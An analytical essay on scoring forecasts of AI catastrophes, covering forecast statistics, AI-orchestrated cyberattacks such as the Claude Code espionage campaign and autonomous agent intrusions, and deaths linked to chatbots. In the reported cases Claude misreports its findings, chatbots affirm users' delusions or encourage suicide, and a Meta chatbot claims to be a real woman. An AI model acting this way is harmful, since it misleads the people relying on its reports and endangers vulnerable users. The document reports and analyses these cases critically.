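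A sceptic who gave the same question 20% has a hazard rate of −ln(0.80) / 6.12, or 0.036 a year, which implies a 96% chance of no event by 5 December 2026. If there was none, the likelihood ratio is 0.96 / 0.76, or about 1.3 in the sceptic's favour. Someone who had given the two forecasters equal odds of being right should now give the sceptic 56%. The log score makes the same comparison. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that adding up log scores for independent events gives the logarithm of the probability a forecaster assigned to everything that happened. The difference between two forecasters' totals is therefore the logarithm of their likelihood ratio.

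A qualifying event would have been much stronger evidence than the lack of one so far. The first forecaster gave it a 24% chance by this date and the sceptic less than 4%, so it would have favoured the first forecaster by more than 6 to 1. If the deadline passes with no event, the ratio will favour the sceptic by 0.80 / 0.20, or 4 to 1, which is the most the sceptic can gain from a lack of disasters.

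The calculations so far assume a constant hazard rate. But AI systems are becoming more capable and people are giving them more to do, so the risk may be rising, which would change the results. In the table below, a steadily rising hazard starts from zero and grows by the same amount each year. The two forecasters' totals for the whole period stay at 80% and 20%.

| Hazard rate | Chance of no event by 5 December 2026, for the 80% forecaster | Same, for the sceptic | Likelihood ratio in the sceptic's favour | What the 80% becomes |
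|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 76% | 96% | 1.27 | 74% |
| Rising steadily since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 | 85% | 98% | 1.15 | 77% |
| Rising steadily from zero on 17 November 2025 | 95% | 99% | 1.04 | 79% |

The last row is unrealistic, since AI systems could already cause serious accidents in November 2025, but it shows how a forecaster can escape almost any penalty by expecting the danger to come late. The best protection is to ask forecasters in advance for a probability for each year, as Lehmann recommends. The traders on Manifold's $1 billion question provided these, and their October 2025 forecasts imply nearly constant hazard rates of about 0.20 in 2026, 0.24 a year in 2027 and 2028, and 0.23 a year in 2029 and 2030. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implied a rise from roughly 0.03 a year until the end of 2031 to 0.05 a year over the following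 four years, so their forecast is even harder to test early.

The calculation also treats each forecaster as certain about the hazard rate. Someone who is unsure should lower their forecast a little faster, because a quiet year is also evidence that the rate is low. A person who thinks the 80% forecaster and the sceptic are equally likely to be right starts at 50%, and should be at 42% after the quiet period. Someone who starts at 50% but is certain of a constant hazard rate should be at 44%. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, rests on the same principle. Epoch AI's *A time invariant version of Laplace's rule* explains that the estimate keeps falling as time passes without the event but never reaches zero.

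### Choices that can reverse a verdict

A forecast can be scored only after someone decides whether a qualifying event has happened. The 80% forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.04 if the ruling is "yes" and 0.64 if it is "no". The sceptic's scores are reversed, so changing a single disputed ruling changes which forecaster scores better.

Disputes about causation are the most likely to do this. The Manifold question on $1 billion of damage requires AI to be a but-for cause. *California SB 53* (2025) has a much looser test, under which a risk is catastrophic if a developer's most advanced model would "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. If criminals used a chatbot to help with a $1.5 billion cyberattack that they could have carried out without it, the attack could meet California's test but not Manifold's.

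At best, investigators might be able to say that AI raises such an attack's chance of success from 30% to 60%. About half of the successful attacks would then have succeeded without AI, but investigators couldn't tell which ones. The same problem arises with air strikes on targets that an AI system suggested. A strict judge could reject every one of these cases for lack of proof, even if AI had doubled the number of disasters.

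Harm that accumulates poses a similar problem. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts *decisive* risks, where one event destroys humanity or its prospects, with *accumulative* risks, where many smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. The paper is about existential catastrophe, but the distinction matters just as much for a threshold of 100 deaths. California's definition, like Manifold's $1 billion question, requires the harm to come from a single incident.

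Counting cumulative harm also changes how to update the forecast. If a type of AI system causes 20 deaths a year, the total will reach the threshold of 100 after five years. After the first year, the forecast should rise because the system is on course to reach the threshold, but a hazard-rate calculation would lower it because no qualifying event has occurred. However, in a large enough population, almost any widely used product will eventually be linked to 100 deaths, so one would have to subtract the number of deaths that would have happened anyway (the base rate).

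Vague predictions can't be scored, because a scoring rule needs a probability. "AI may soon cause a major disaster" is compatible with a 5% chance and with a 60% chance. If nothing happens, the Brier score is 0.0025 in the first case and 0.36 in the second, so whoever translates "may" into a number decides how well the prediction did. "Soon" is worse, because a prediction without a deadline can never turn out wrong. The fairest approach is to leave these statements unscored, whether they come from people who worry about AI or people who dismiss the danger. They can still be useful, for example to show whether somebody anticipated the right kind of accident.

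### Picking forecasts after the event

After a disaster, journalists look for the people who predicted it. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* why this is a bad way to find good forecasters. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and two forecasters with the same information. One made the best possible use of it, and the other always predicted a much more extreme result. Over all the outcomes, the extremist's average error was 2.51, against 0.64 for the good forecaster. But among the most extreme 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.16 against 1.35. If people check forecasts only after calamities, a forecaster who always predicts calamity can look better than a good one. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters who know this have a reason to exaggerate, since nobody will check their forecasts of disasters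 that never come.

People who give a disaster a low probability can face serious consequences if it happens. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. According to Serafini and colleagues, the estimated chance of a strong earthquake in the area had been around 0.1% in the days before, and that estimate may well have been correct even though the earthquake happened.

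The forecaster with the best score may not be the most skilled, even when everyone answers the same questions. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions. When the best contestants were extremely accurate, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th best. The top few made nearly identical forecasts, while some of the many weaker contestants scored higher because their errors happened to be in the direction that events took. The effect was weaker when even the best contestants made sizeable errors, as forecasters of AI disasters surely do. But thousands of people have now made predictions about AI, so some of them will have predicted any given accident by luck.

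Selection can also work in the other direction. A critic who collects only alarming predictions whose dates have passed will find plenty of failures but miss the alarming predictions that came true and the reassuring ones that didn't. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping forecasts by their stated probability, never by their outcome. For AI disasters, that means taking every forecast of around 80%, including the forgotten ones, and counting how many came true. It also means deciding what counts as caused by AI before looking at the events.

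## Cyberattacks carried out with AI

The comparison starts with cyberattacks because several forecasts about them have passed their deadlines and investigators have reported hundreds of cases. This section covers attacks that a person or a government launched. In July 2026, an AI model under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but that case is closer to an accident because nobody had ordered the attack.

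### What forecasters expected

In February 2018, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which looked about five years ahead. They argued that hackers had to choose between attacking many targets crudely and attacking a few well, because a careful attack takes hours of skilled work. If AI did that work, one hacker could attack many targets well. They also expected new kinds of attack, including automated hacking and impersonation with synthetic voices.

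Brundage and Avin gave no probabilities and set no thresholds, so nobody can score their forecast, but they were right about the direction. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of attacks in which someone has reported or credibly suspected the use of AI, has only five entries for 2023, all of them impersonations using cloned voices or faces. The first entries in which AI did part of the hacking date from 2025, about two years later than the period Brundage and Avin had in mind.

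Two Metaculus questions from 2023 did have deadlines. The one by dschwarz and will_aldred, on a $1 billion infrastructure disaster, ended at 0.5%. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) covered any major attack before 2025 in which a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind ChatGPT, played an important part. Its 132 forecasters ended at 0.4%. Both questions resolved no, but both figures come from the end of the forecasting period, when there was hardly any time left for an attack. A forecast of 0.4% in September 2023, when the second question opened, would have shown far more foresight than the same forecast in late December 2024.

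The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has made more useful forecasts, because its analysts use an official scale that ties each phrase to a range of probabilities. "Almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" means 80% to 90%, and a "realistic possibility" means 40% to just under 50%. "Unlikely" means 25% to 35%, which is much higher than many readers would assume. The scale has a separate phrase, "remote chance", for anything up to 5%.

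The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. The NCSC thought more advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025, and sophisticated uses were highly likely to remain limited to groups with good training data, expertise and money. It expected AI to help most with deceiving people, such as through better phishing emails. For moving around inside a network after a break-in, it expected even the best state hackers to get only "minimal uplift" from AI.

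The second assessment, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out on 7 May 2025. It judged that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely by 2027, meaning a 25% to 35% chance. It also said that skilled people would need to stay involved, but gave no probability for this. It said it was highly likely that criminals would use AI more by 2027 and that AI tools would let a wider range of groups break into computers.

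### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, in an espionage campaign. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the company's account. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored it. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that they broke into a handful. Some journalists wrongly reported that the hackers broke into all of them. For example, CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* begins by stating that the group had breached at least 30 organisations.

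Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as starting a break-in and selecting which data to take. Anthropic estimated that they made perhaps four to six of these decisions per campaign. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

Claude often overstated its findings, reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as secret discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic first announced that Claude had sent thousands of requests per second, but corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

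Outside researchers mostly objected to the lack of evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no *indicators of compromise*, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same hackers have attacked them. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same complaint. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a consultant who called Anthropic's account "90% Flex 10% Value". Beaumont also said the hackers used only standard methods that defenders could already detect.

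Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Those recipients could use the findings for defence, but the public has only Anthropic's word for the 80% to 90% figure. Anthropic has mixed incentives, since misuse of its product is embarrassing but also advertises how capable the product is.

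Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, noted that nobody outside Anthropic knew which tasks AI had really sped up and which the hackers could have done with ordinary tools. Klein estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. If so, the campaign would probably have happened without AI, since a government that wants to spy on 30 organisations can find ten hackers, but it might have cost more.

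Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose maker was likely to catch them. She suggested they might have wanted to be seen. Klein based the attribution on the choice of targets, overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, and evidence he could not disclose. The hackers also worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, though anyone could imitate that schedule.

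GTG-1002 did not meet the NCSC's description of a fully automated attack. Klein said that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic", and that the hardest part was the software that coordinated Claude, which people had built. But the attack counts against the forecast of "minimal uplift" in the NCSC's first assessment. Within two years, an AI was moving through victims' networks by itself, with people only reviewing the stolen passwords and approving access to the most sensitive systems.

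### The attacks of 2026

A year later, Anthropic wrote that every type of attacker it investigated had adopted GTG-1002's approach. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026 that the company selected because they were notable. AI carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations in the report, while people still chose the targets and reviewed what to steal.

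The main espionage case involved a Russian-speaking hacker whose methods and targets matched those of Russian state espionage. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including some that appeared only in the hacker's plans. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* nonetheless describes a campaign that "hit" more than 20 organisations. The hacker stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency and a drone company's complete software kit for a vision system.

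The criminal cases were larger. Anthropic linked several to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment for not publishing it. One affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and AI agents did nearly all the work of copying login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. At a technology provider, the criminals took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records. After targeting an energy company, they said they could control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes. If true, that would be a near miss, but the criminals had an incentive to exaggerate in order to get paid.

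The clearest case of automation began on 25 September that year, when a Chinese-speaking hacker set AI agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, using instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. By the middle of October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at more than 100 companies, according to *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in Claims Journal. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Snorre Fagerland, the security researcher who discovered the campaign, estimated that the hacker spent about $5,000 on AI models. That is about $50 for each success, or $4 for each website attempted.

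The victims included the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins, but the known consequences were minor. Deere had no indication that the agents had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja said the agents had entered a separate site with only product support information, and Cummins was investigating a site that a supplier ran for it. Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the hacker had taken.

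During the same weeks, hackers broke into South Korean banks. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reported that breaches at seven or more financial institutions had exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people, including their incomes and borrowing history. Three days later, The Straits Times' *South Korea, Japan buffeted by hacks as AI lowers bar for cybercriminals* (2026) reported that nine South Korean banks were under investigation and described attacks on Japanese companies such as SoftBank and Daiwa Securities.

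South Korea's president said only that "signs have emerged" of AI agents in at least some of the bank attacks. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports the security company CrowdStrike's conclusion that an unidentified hacker, probably a Chinese speaker, had used language models and a Chinese-made security testing tool. This attribution is much weaker than Anthropic's for GTG-1002, since a Chinese speaker might not work for the Chinese state.

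*AI Hacking Incidents* puts these cases in a longer series. By 17 November 2026 it had 289 entries.

| Year | Reported attacks with AI | Attacks in which AI did some of the hacking itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The AI ran on its own in 25 of the 289 attacks, was semi-autonomous in 67, and only assisted a person in the other 197. The list classes the evidence that attackers used AI as confirmed in about half of the cases, and only 57 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers. The list also misses a great deal. Anthropic alone banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The total grew partly because people now look for AI in attacks much more, but the change from none to 79 in the last column is too large to explain that way.

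### Known losses

The autumn campaign shows that hacking has become cheap, but there is little sign of losses as large as those in disaster forecasts. As of 5 December 2026, no credible public report had attributed losses near $1 billion to an attack carried out with AI.

The largest quantified losses seem to come from deepfake fraud. *AI Hacking Incidents* includes a Hong Kong romance-fraud syndicate that took HK$360 million (about $46 million) by October 2024, but rates the syndicate's use of AI as only suspected. The syndicate's total is nearly twice the $25 million that a finance employee sent to fraudsters after the deepfake video conference in early 2024, and less than a twentieth of $1 billion.

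The known sums from AI-assisted hacking are smaller. In October 2026, South Korean police broke up a ring that had allegedly stolen 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations over about a year and had used AI tools on 60 of them. The ring demanded a total of 360 million won (roughly $250,000) from 38 victims, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). The same month, a hacker's AI agent broke into accounts at OpenCode, an AI programming platform, and spent their owners' money, with some users losing as much as $1,700 (Forlini, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, 2026). In November, India's cybersecurity agency warned of AI-assisted attacks that had triggered unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized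 Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026).

These figures are a lower limit, because companies rarely publish what an attack cost them and stolen government secrets have no market price. Damage estimates can also depend more on how stolen data is valued than on the attack itself. If each of the 8.2 million Korean records represents $122 of harm, the ring did $1 billion of damage, or 4,000 times what it asked for. No such estimate would have settled Manifold's $1 billion question, because the ring attacked many organisations over a year and the damage had to come from a single event.

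Some cyberattacks cause more than $1 billion of damage without AI. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost companies around the world about $10 billion, by the US government's estimate, years before language models could write useful code. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, with no known help from AI. Attacks of this size will presumably continue, and as more hackers use AI, the next one will probably involve it in some way. A forecast that only requires AI to be involved could then come true even if AI had not made such attacks more common.

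Semperis, a company that sells protection against ransomware, recently surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals. Of the ransomware victims among them, 84% reported that the attackers had used AI. That figure is the share of victims who believe AI was used, not the share of attacks, as the CBS News headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* suggests. Victims see locked files and a ransom note, and usually have to guess what software the attackers used.

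### How the forecasts did

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack that uses a language model before 2025 (Metaculus) | 0.4% at the end | No | 0.000016 |
| $1 billion infrastructure disaster attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025 (Metaculus) | 0.5% at the end | No | 0.000025 |
| AI increases the volume and impact of attacks by January 2026 (NCSC, 2024) | At least 95% | Probably yes | At most 0.0025 if yes |
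| More advanced uses of AI before 2025 (NCSC, 2024) | 25% to 35% | No | 0.06 to 0.12 |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks, to 2027 (NCSC, 2025) | 25% to 35% | Probably yes | 0.42 to 0.56 if yes, 0.06 to 0.12 if no |

The forecast that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks is hard to check, because attacks can increase for other reasons. The NCSC's analysts wrote that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that hackers were using AI effectively. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that hackers took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move from a first break-in to a victim's other systems, 65% faster than in 2024. AI may explain much of that increase in speed or very little. The forecast is probably still correct, because by January 2026 AI agents were carrying out attacks that would otherwise have needed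 more people, and some of those attacks would surely not have happened without AI.

The last row depends on whether the autumn campaign was "advanced" and "end-to-end". On balance, it probably was. The NCSC's analysts were thinking of automation that would remove the need for a skilled operator during the attack, and this hacker did almost nothing after giving the instructions. Fagerland, who has worked in cybersecurity for nearly 30 years, thought the campaign showed AI agents carrying out complex intrusions from start to finish without human help. In one case, when the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, they looked for other systems connected to the company and spent hours breaking into one. A sceptic could object that the agents failed at more than 90% of the websites, that the known victims lost little of importance, and that an end-to-end attack should include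 stealing something.

If so, full automation arrived within 17 months of a forecast that gave it about a 30% chance over a longer period. That forecast scores poorly on its own, but it is little evidence that the NCSC's analysts are badly calibrated. They called two dated developments unlikely, and one of them happened. If both had a 30% chance and were independent, exactly one would happen 42% of the time. The analysts made a worse mistake when they said, without qualification, that skilled people would need to stay involved.

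Forecasts about damage have been more accurate than forecasts about autonomy. If the two Metaculus questions had run until the end of 2026, the one about a $1 billion disaster would probably still be on track to resolve no. The one about a major attack using a language model could well have resolved yes, depending on whether "major" referred to the number of victims or the harm to them.

One reason for the difference may be that AI has made ordinary crimes cheaper without giving criminals a motive for larger ones. A thief who can break into a hundred websites for $5,000 has no reason to black out a city. Governments that might want to do that already had capable hackers, and they have reasons to hold back, such as fear of retaliation. Another reason may be that attackers have not had the best models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos,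 in the period it reviewed, so most of the record comes from weaker ones. This advantage for defenders may be temporary, since hackers can also download increasingly capable open models, as Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Forlini.

None of these attacks counts towards the two Metaculus questions on AI malfunctions, whatever the damage, because the models did what the attackers wanted. An attack like the autumn campaign could count towards Manifold's $1 billion question, since the AI did the planning as well as the hacking, but it would need to do far more damage. If the campaign is treated as one event with 100 victims, they would have to lose an average of $10 million each.

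### Warnings that are still open

In 2026, people in the industry made several predictions of much worse attacks. In February, Axios asked seven former officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled attack would look like. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was sure an attack on an unprecedented scale would come: "Maybe one year, five years? We just don't know." Several others worried most about electricity and water, and one about hospitals. Easterly disagreed with the premise and expected "a quiet evolution of familiar tactics". That forecast fits the record so far, but it is hard to disprove because almost any attack short of a disaster would fit it.

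In April, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned of a "world-shaking" cyberattack. Gülen (2026) gives the deadline as the end of the year in one sentence and as the next 12 months in another, so it is either 31 December 2026 or April 2027. No attack that fits the description had happened by 5 December. Altman said only that such an attack was "totally possible", so he will not have been wrong if none happens by either date.

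In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other organisations warned in an open letter that there were only months left to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water plants and other essential services. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* points out that the signatories offered no commitments, deadlines or specific investments. It also mentions that US water systems have already been attacked with a program that AI had apparently written. Many of the signatories sell cybersecurity or AI products, so they have a commercial interest in the warning but also better information than most people.

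The most specific warning came in October. Anadolu Agency's *AI firms prepare for backlash over potential catastrophic event* summarises an Axios report that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately preparing for the political reaction to a catastrophe. They feared a major AI-driven cyberattack that would disrupt banking, internet access, electricity or water, and industry insiders said it could happen within six to 12 months, or between April and October 2027. The warning describes the harm and gives a date range but no probability, and the executives did not say how many people would have to lose power, or for how long.

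An open Metaculus question comes closer to a proper forecast. In November 2025, Metaculus users gave an 11% chance that a cyberattack on AI systems would cause a significant power blackout in the United States before 2028. The question covers only one of the disasters that the executives fear, and only attacks *on* AI systems. If hackers used AI agents to shut down a power station that had no AI of its own, the blackout would not count.

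## Deaths linked to chatbots

Attacks carried out with AI have mostly harmed their victims' finances and privacy, but chatbots have had some part in dozens of reported deaths. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, made the best-known prediction of such deaths. In December 2022 WIRED published his forecast that in 2023 "we may well see our first death by chatbot". He had written it in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT, and expected that the cause of such a death would be hard to establish. In *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, he later described it as a prediction of a chatbot-related death, "perhaps by suicide".

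In two earlier warnings, researchers had described the danger in general terms, without estimating how many people would be harmed or when. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind warned in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) that people who think of a chatbot as human may trust it too much and use it in unsafe ways. In 2023 the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis, about two years before newspapers began reporting such cases.

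In October 2025 Gartner, a research and consulting company, predicted that "death by AI" legal claims would exceed either 1,000 or 2,000 by the end of 2026, depending on the copy of the announcement. The figure is 1,000 in an Australian copy of the press release and in same-day coverage by the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025). It is 2,000 in the release on the company's own website, Gartner (2025), and again in Gartner (2026), published in April. It is unclear when or why the number doubled. According to SiliconANGLE, the prediction also covers self-driving cars and bad medical recommendations, so it could come true even if chatbots accounted for only some of the claims.

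### Suicides

The first widely reported case came in March 2023. A Belgian man in his thirties, married with two young children, died by suicide after talking for six weeks to Eliza, a chatbot on an app called Chai. His widow shared the chat logs with journalists, so there is little doubt about what the chatbot wrote. He had become extremely anxious about climate change, and he suggested sacrificing himself if Eliza would use AI to save humanity. The chatbot never urged him to get help in their final exchange. His widow was convinced that he would still be alive if he had not talked to the chatbot.

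Marcus reported that the man's therapist also thought the chatbot partly responsible, but added that the man was clearly vulnerable already. A newspaper article stored as AI Incident Database's *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023) dates the first signs of trouble to about two years earlier. The headline wrongly names ChatGPT, when the chatbot ran on GPT-J, an unrelated free model. OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023) repeats the mistake in its machine-written explanation, which also states that the death resulted directly from the chatbot, though nobody can know that. Chai's founder acknowledged the death and had the app show supportive messages when users raised dangerous subjects, but a journalist at Vice could still get harmful answers about suicide.

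Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October. She alleged that he had become intensely attached to a chatbot that played a television character and had withdrawn from other people. She also alleged that after he expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot sent him loving messages but gave him no proper help. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 the judge let it proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The company added protections for minors, and in November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations. In January 2026 it settled this case and others from four states on undisclosed terms, so no jury will decide what caused Setzer's death.

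Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for about seven months. His parents sued OpenAI in August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling them. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal for years before he used it, and that he misused it. Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline at one point and give a dangerous answer at another. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken during long conversations, and its *Helping people when they need it most* describes efforts to keep them working throughout a conversation and across later ones.

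More families have sued since. In November 2025 two legal groups filed cases against OpenAI over the suicides of people aged 17, 26 and 48, among others. The mother featured in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* sued in June 2026, blaming the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. In another case, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, who died in October 2025, alleges that Google's Gemini convinced his son that he had a sentient AI wife to free, and led him to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport. If that is true, the attempt was one of the most serious near misses involving a chatbot so far.

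### Killings and accidents

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former marketing executive in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself. He believed she was spying on him and trying to poison him, and ChatGPT had repeatedly told him his fears were justified. In Maine, a man who killed his wife in February 2025 had been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day, according to a state psychologist, and thought she had become part machine. Chatbots may well have made these delusions worse, but people with untreated psychosis killed relatives long before chatbots existed, and heavy use can be a symptom of an illness as well as a cause.

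In other cases, a killer used a chatbot to plan the killing. The man accused of shooting two people dead at Florida State University in April 2025 had asked ChatGPT about weapons and timing. Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI a year later, and the widow of one victim sued the company in May 2026. Police have found similar questions in murder cases in Wales, South Korea and Massachusetts. Someone who asks for help with a murder has usually thought of it already, so the claim that the deaths would not have happened without the chatbot is weaker in these cases, unless its answers made the attack possible or more deadly.

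The deadliest case is a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which left eight people dead in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier over scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it because they saw no credible or imminent plan. OpenAI has since changed its rules on when to contact the police. The complaint is mostly about how people at OpenAI handled a warning that existed only because the attacker had used ChatGPT.

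Two deaths that were neither suicides nor killings come closer to meeting the but-for test. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, aged 76, fell while hurrying for a train in New Jersey and died of his injuries. He was on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly claimed to be a real woman and had given him an address. He had been having episodes of confusion, but he would not have been hurrying for that train without the invitation. The other death is described in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The parents of a Chinese woman living in Seattle allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to stop taking her seizure medicine. She already wanted a lower dose, so a court would have to consider whether she would have stopped the medicine anyway.

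### The lawsuits of 2026

Many of the private cases are now before one San Francisco judge, Ethan Schulman, who is handling 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Not all of them involve a death. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would protect the company from stricter product liability rules. The families reply that OpenAI deliberately designed ChatGPT to build emotional intimacy at the expense of safety.

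The Lebanese family's 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib, died in April 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that his father believes ChatGPT persuaded him that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The family alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas without being asked, and did not end the conversation or alert anyone when he wrote about suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, announced the suit and two others in October.

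Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and promoted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. These are mostly consumer-protection cases, so the states may be able to win by showing that OpenAI misled the public, without proving that any particular person would otherwise be alive. A victory would therefore provide little evidence about whether ChatGPT caused deaths that would not have happened without it.

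OpenAI told reporters that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" but accepted that no system is perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all of the states' examples may predate that version, but also that the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the teen version's protections did not work as intended.

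### How many users would die by suicide anyway

So many people use ChatGPT that a large number of them would die by suicide even if it had no effect on anyone. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 8.9 people per 100,000 died by suicide in 2021, as IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) reports. If ChatGPT's users have the same rate as everyone else:

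- Expected suicides among users in a year: 1.2 billion × 8.9 / 100,000 = about 107,000
- Expected suicides in a day: 107,000 / 365 = about 290

The true figure could be quite different, because users are not a random sample of the world's population. They include fewer young children, who rarely die by suicide, and suicide rates vary by region. UN News (2025) gives rates of 4.0 per 100,000 for the Eastern Mediterranean and 11.5 for Africa, which would imply 48,000 and 138,000 deaths if applied to all users. People in distress may also be more or less likely than others to use a chatbot. But no plausible adjustment brings the figure close to the few dozen cases in the news.

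Many of these people will have discussed suicide with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 1.2 billion users, that would be 1.8 million people a week. Most of them will not die by suicide, or even attempt it. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* suggests more than 20 attempts for each death, which would mean over two million attempts a year among ChatGPT's users. But if even 1% of the 107,000 had talked to ChatGPT about suicide, about 1,070 families a year could find a distressing conversation on a dead relative's phone. That could happen even if ChatGPT had no effect on the suicide rate.

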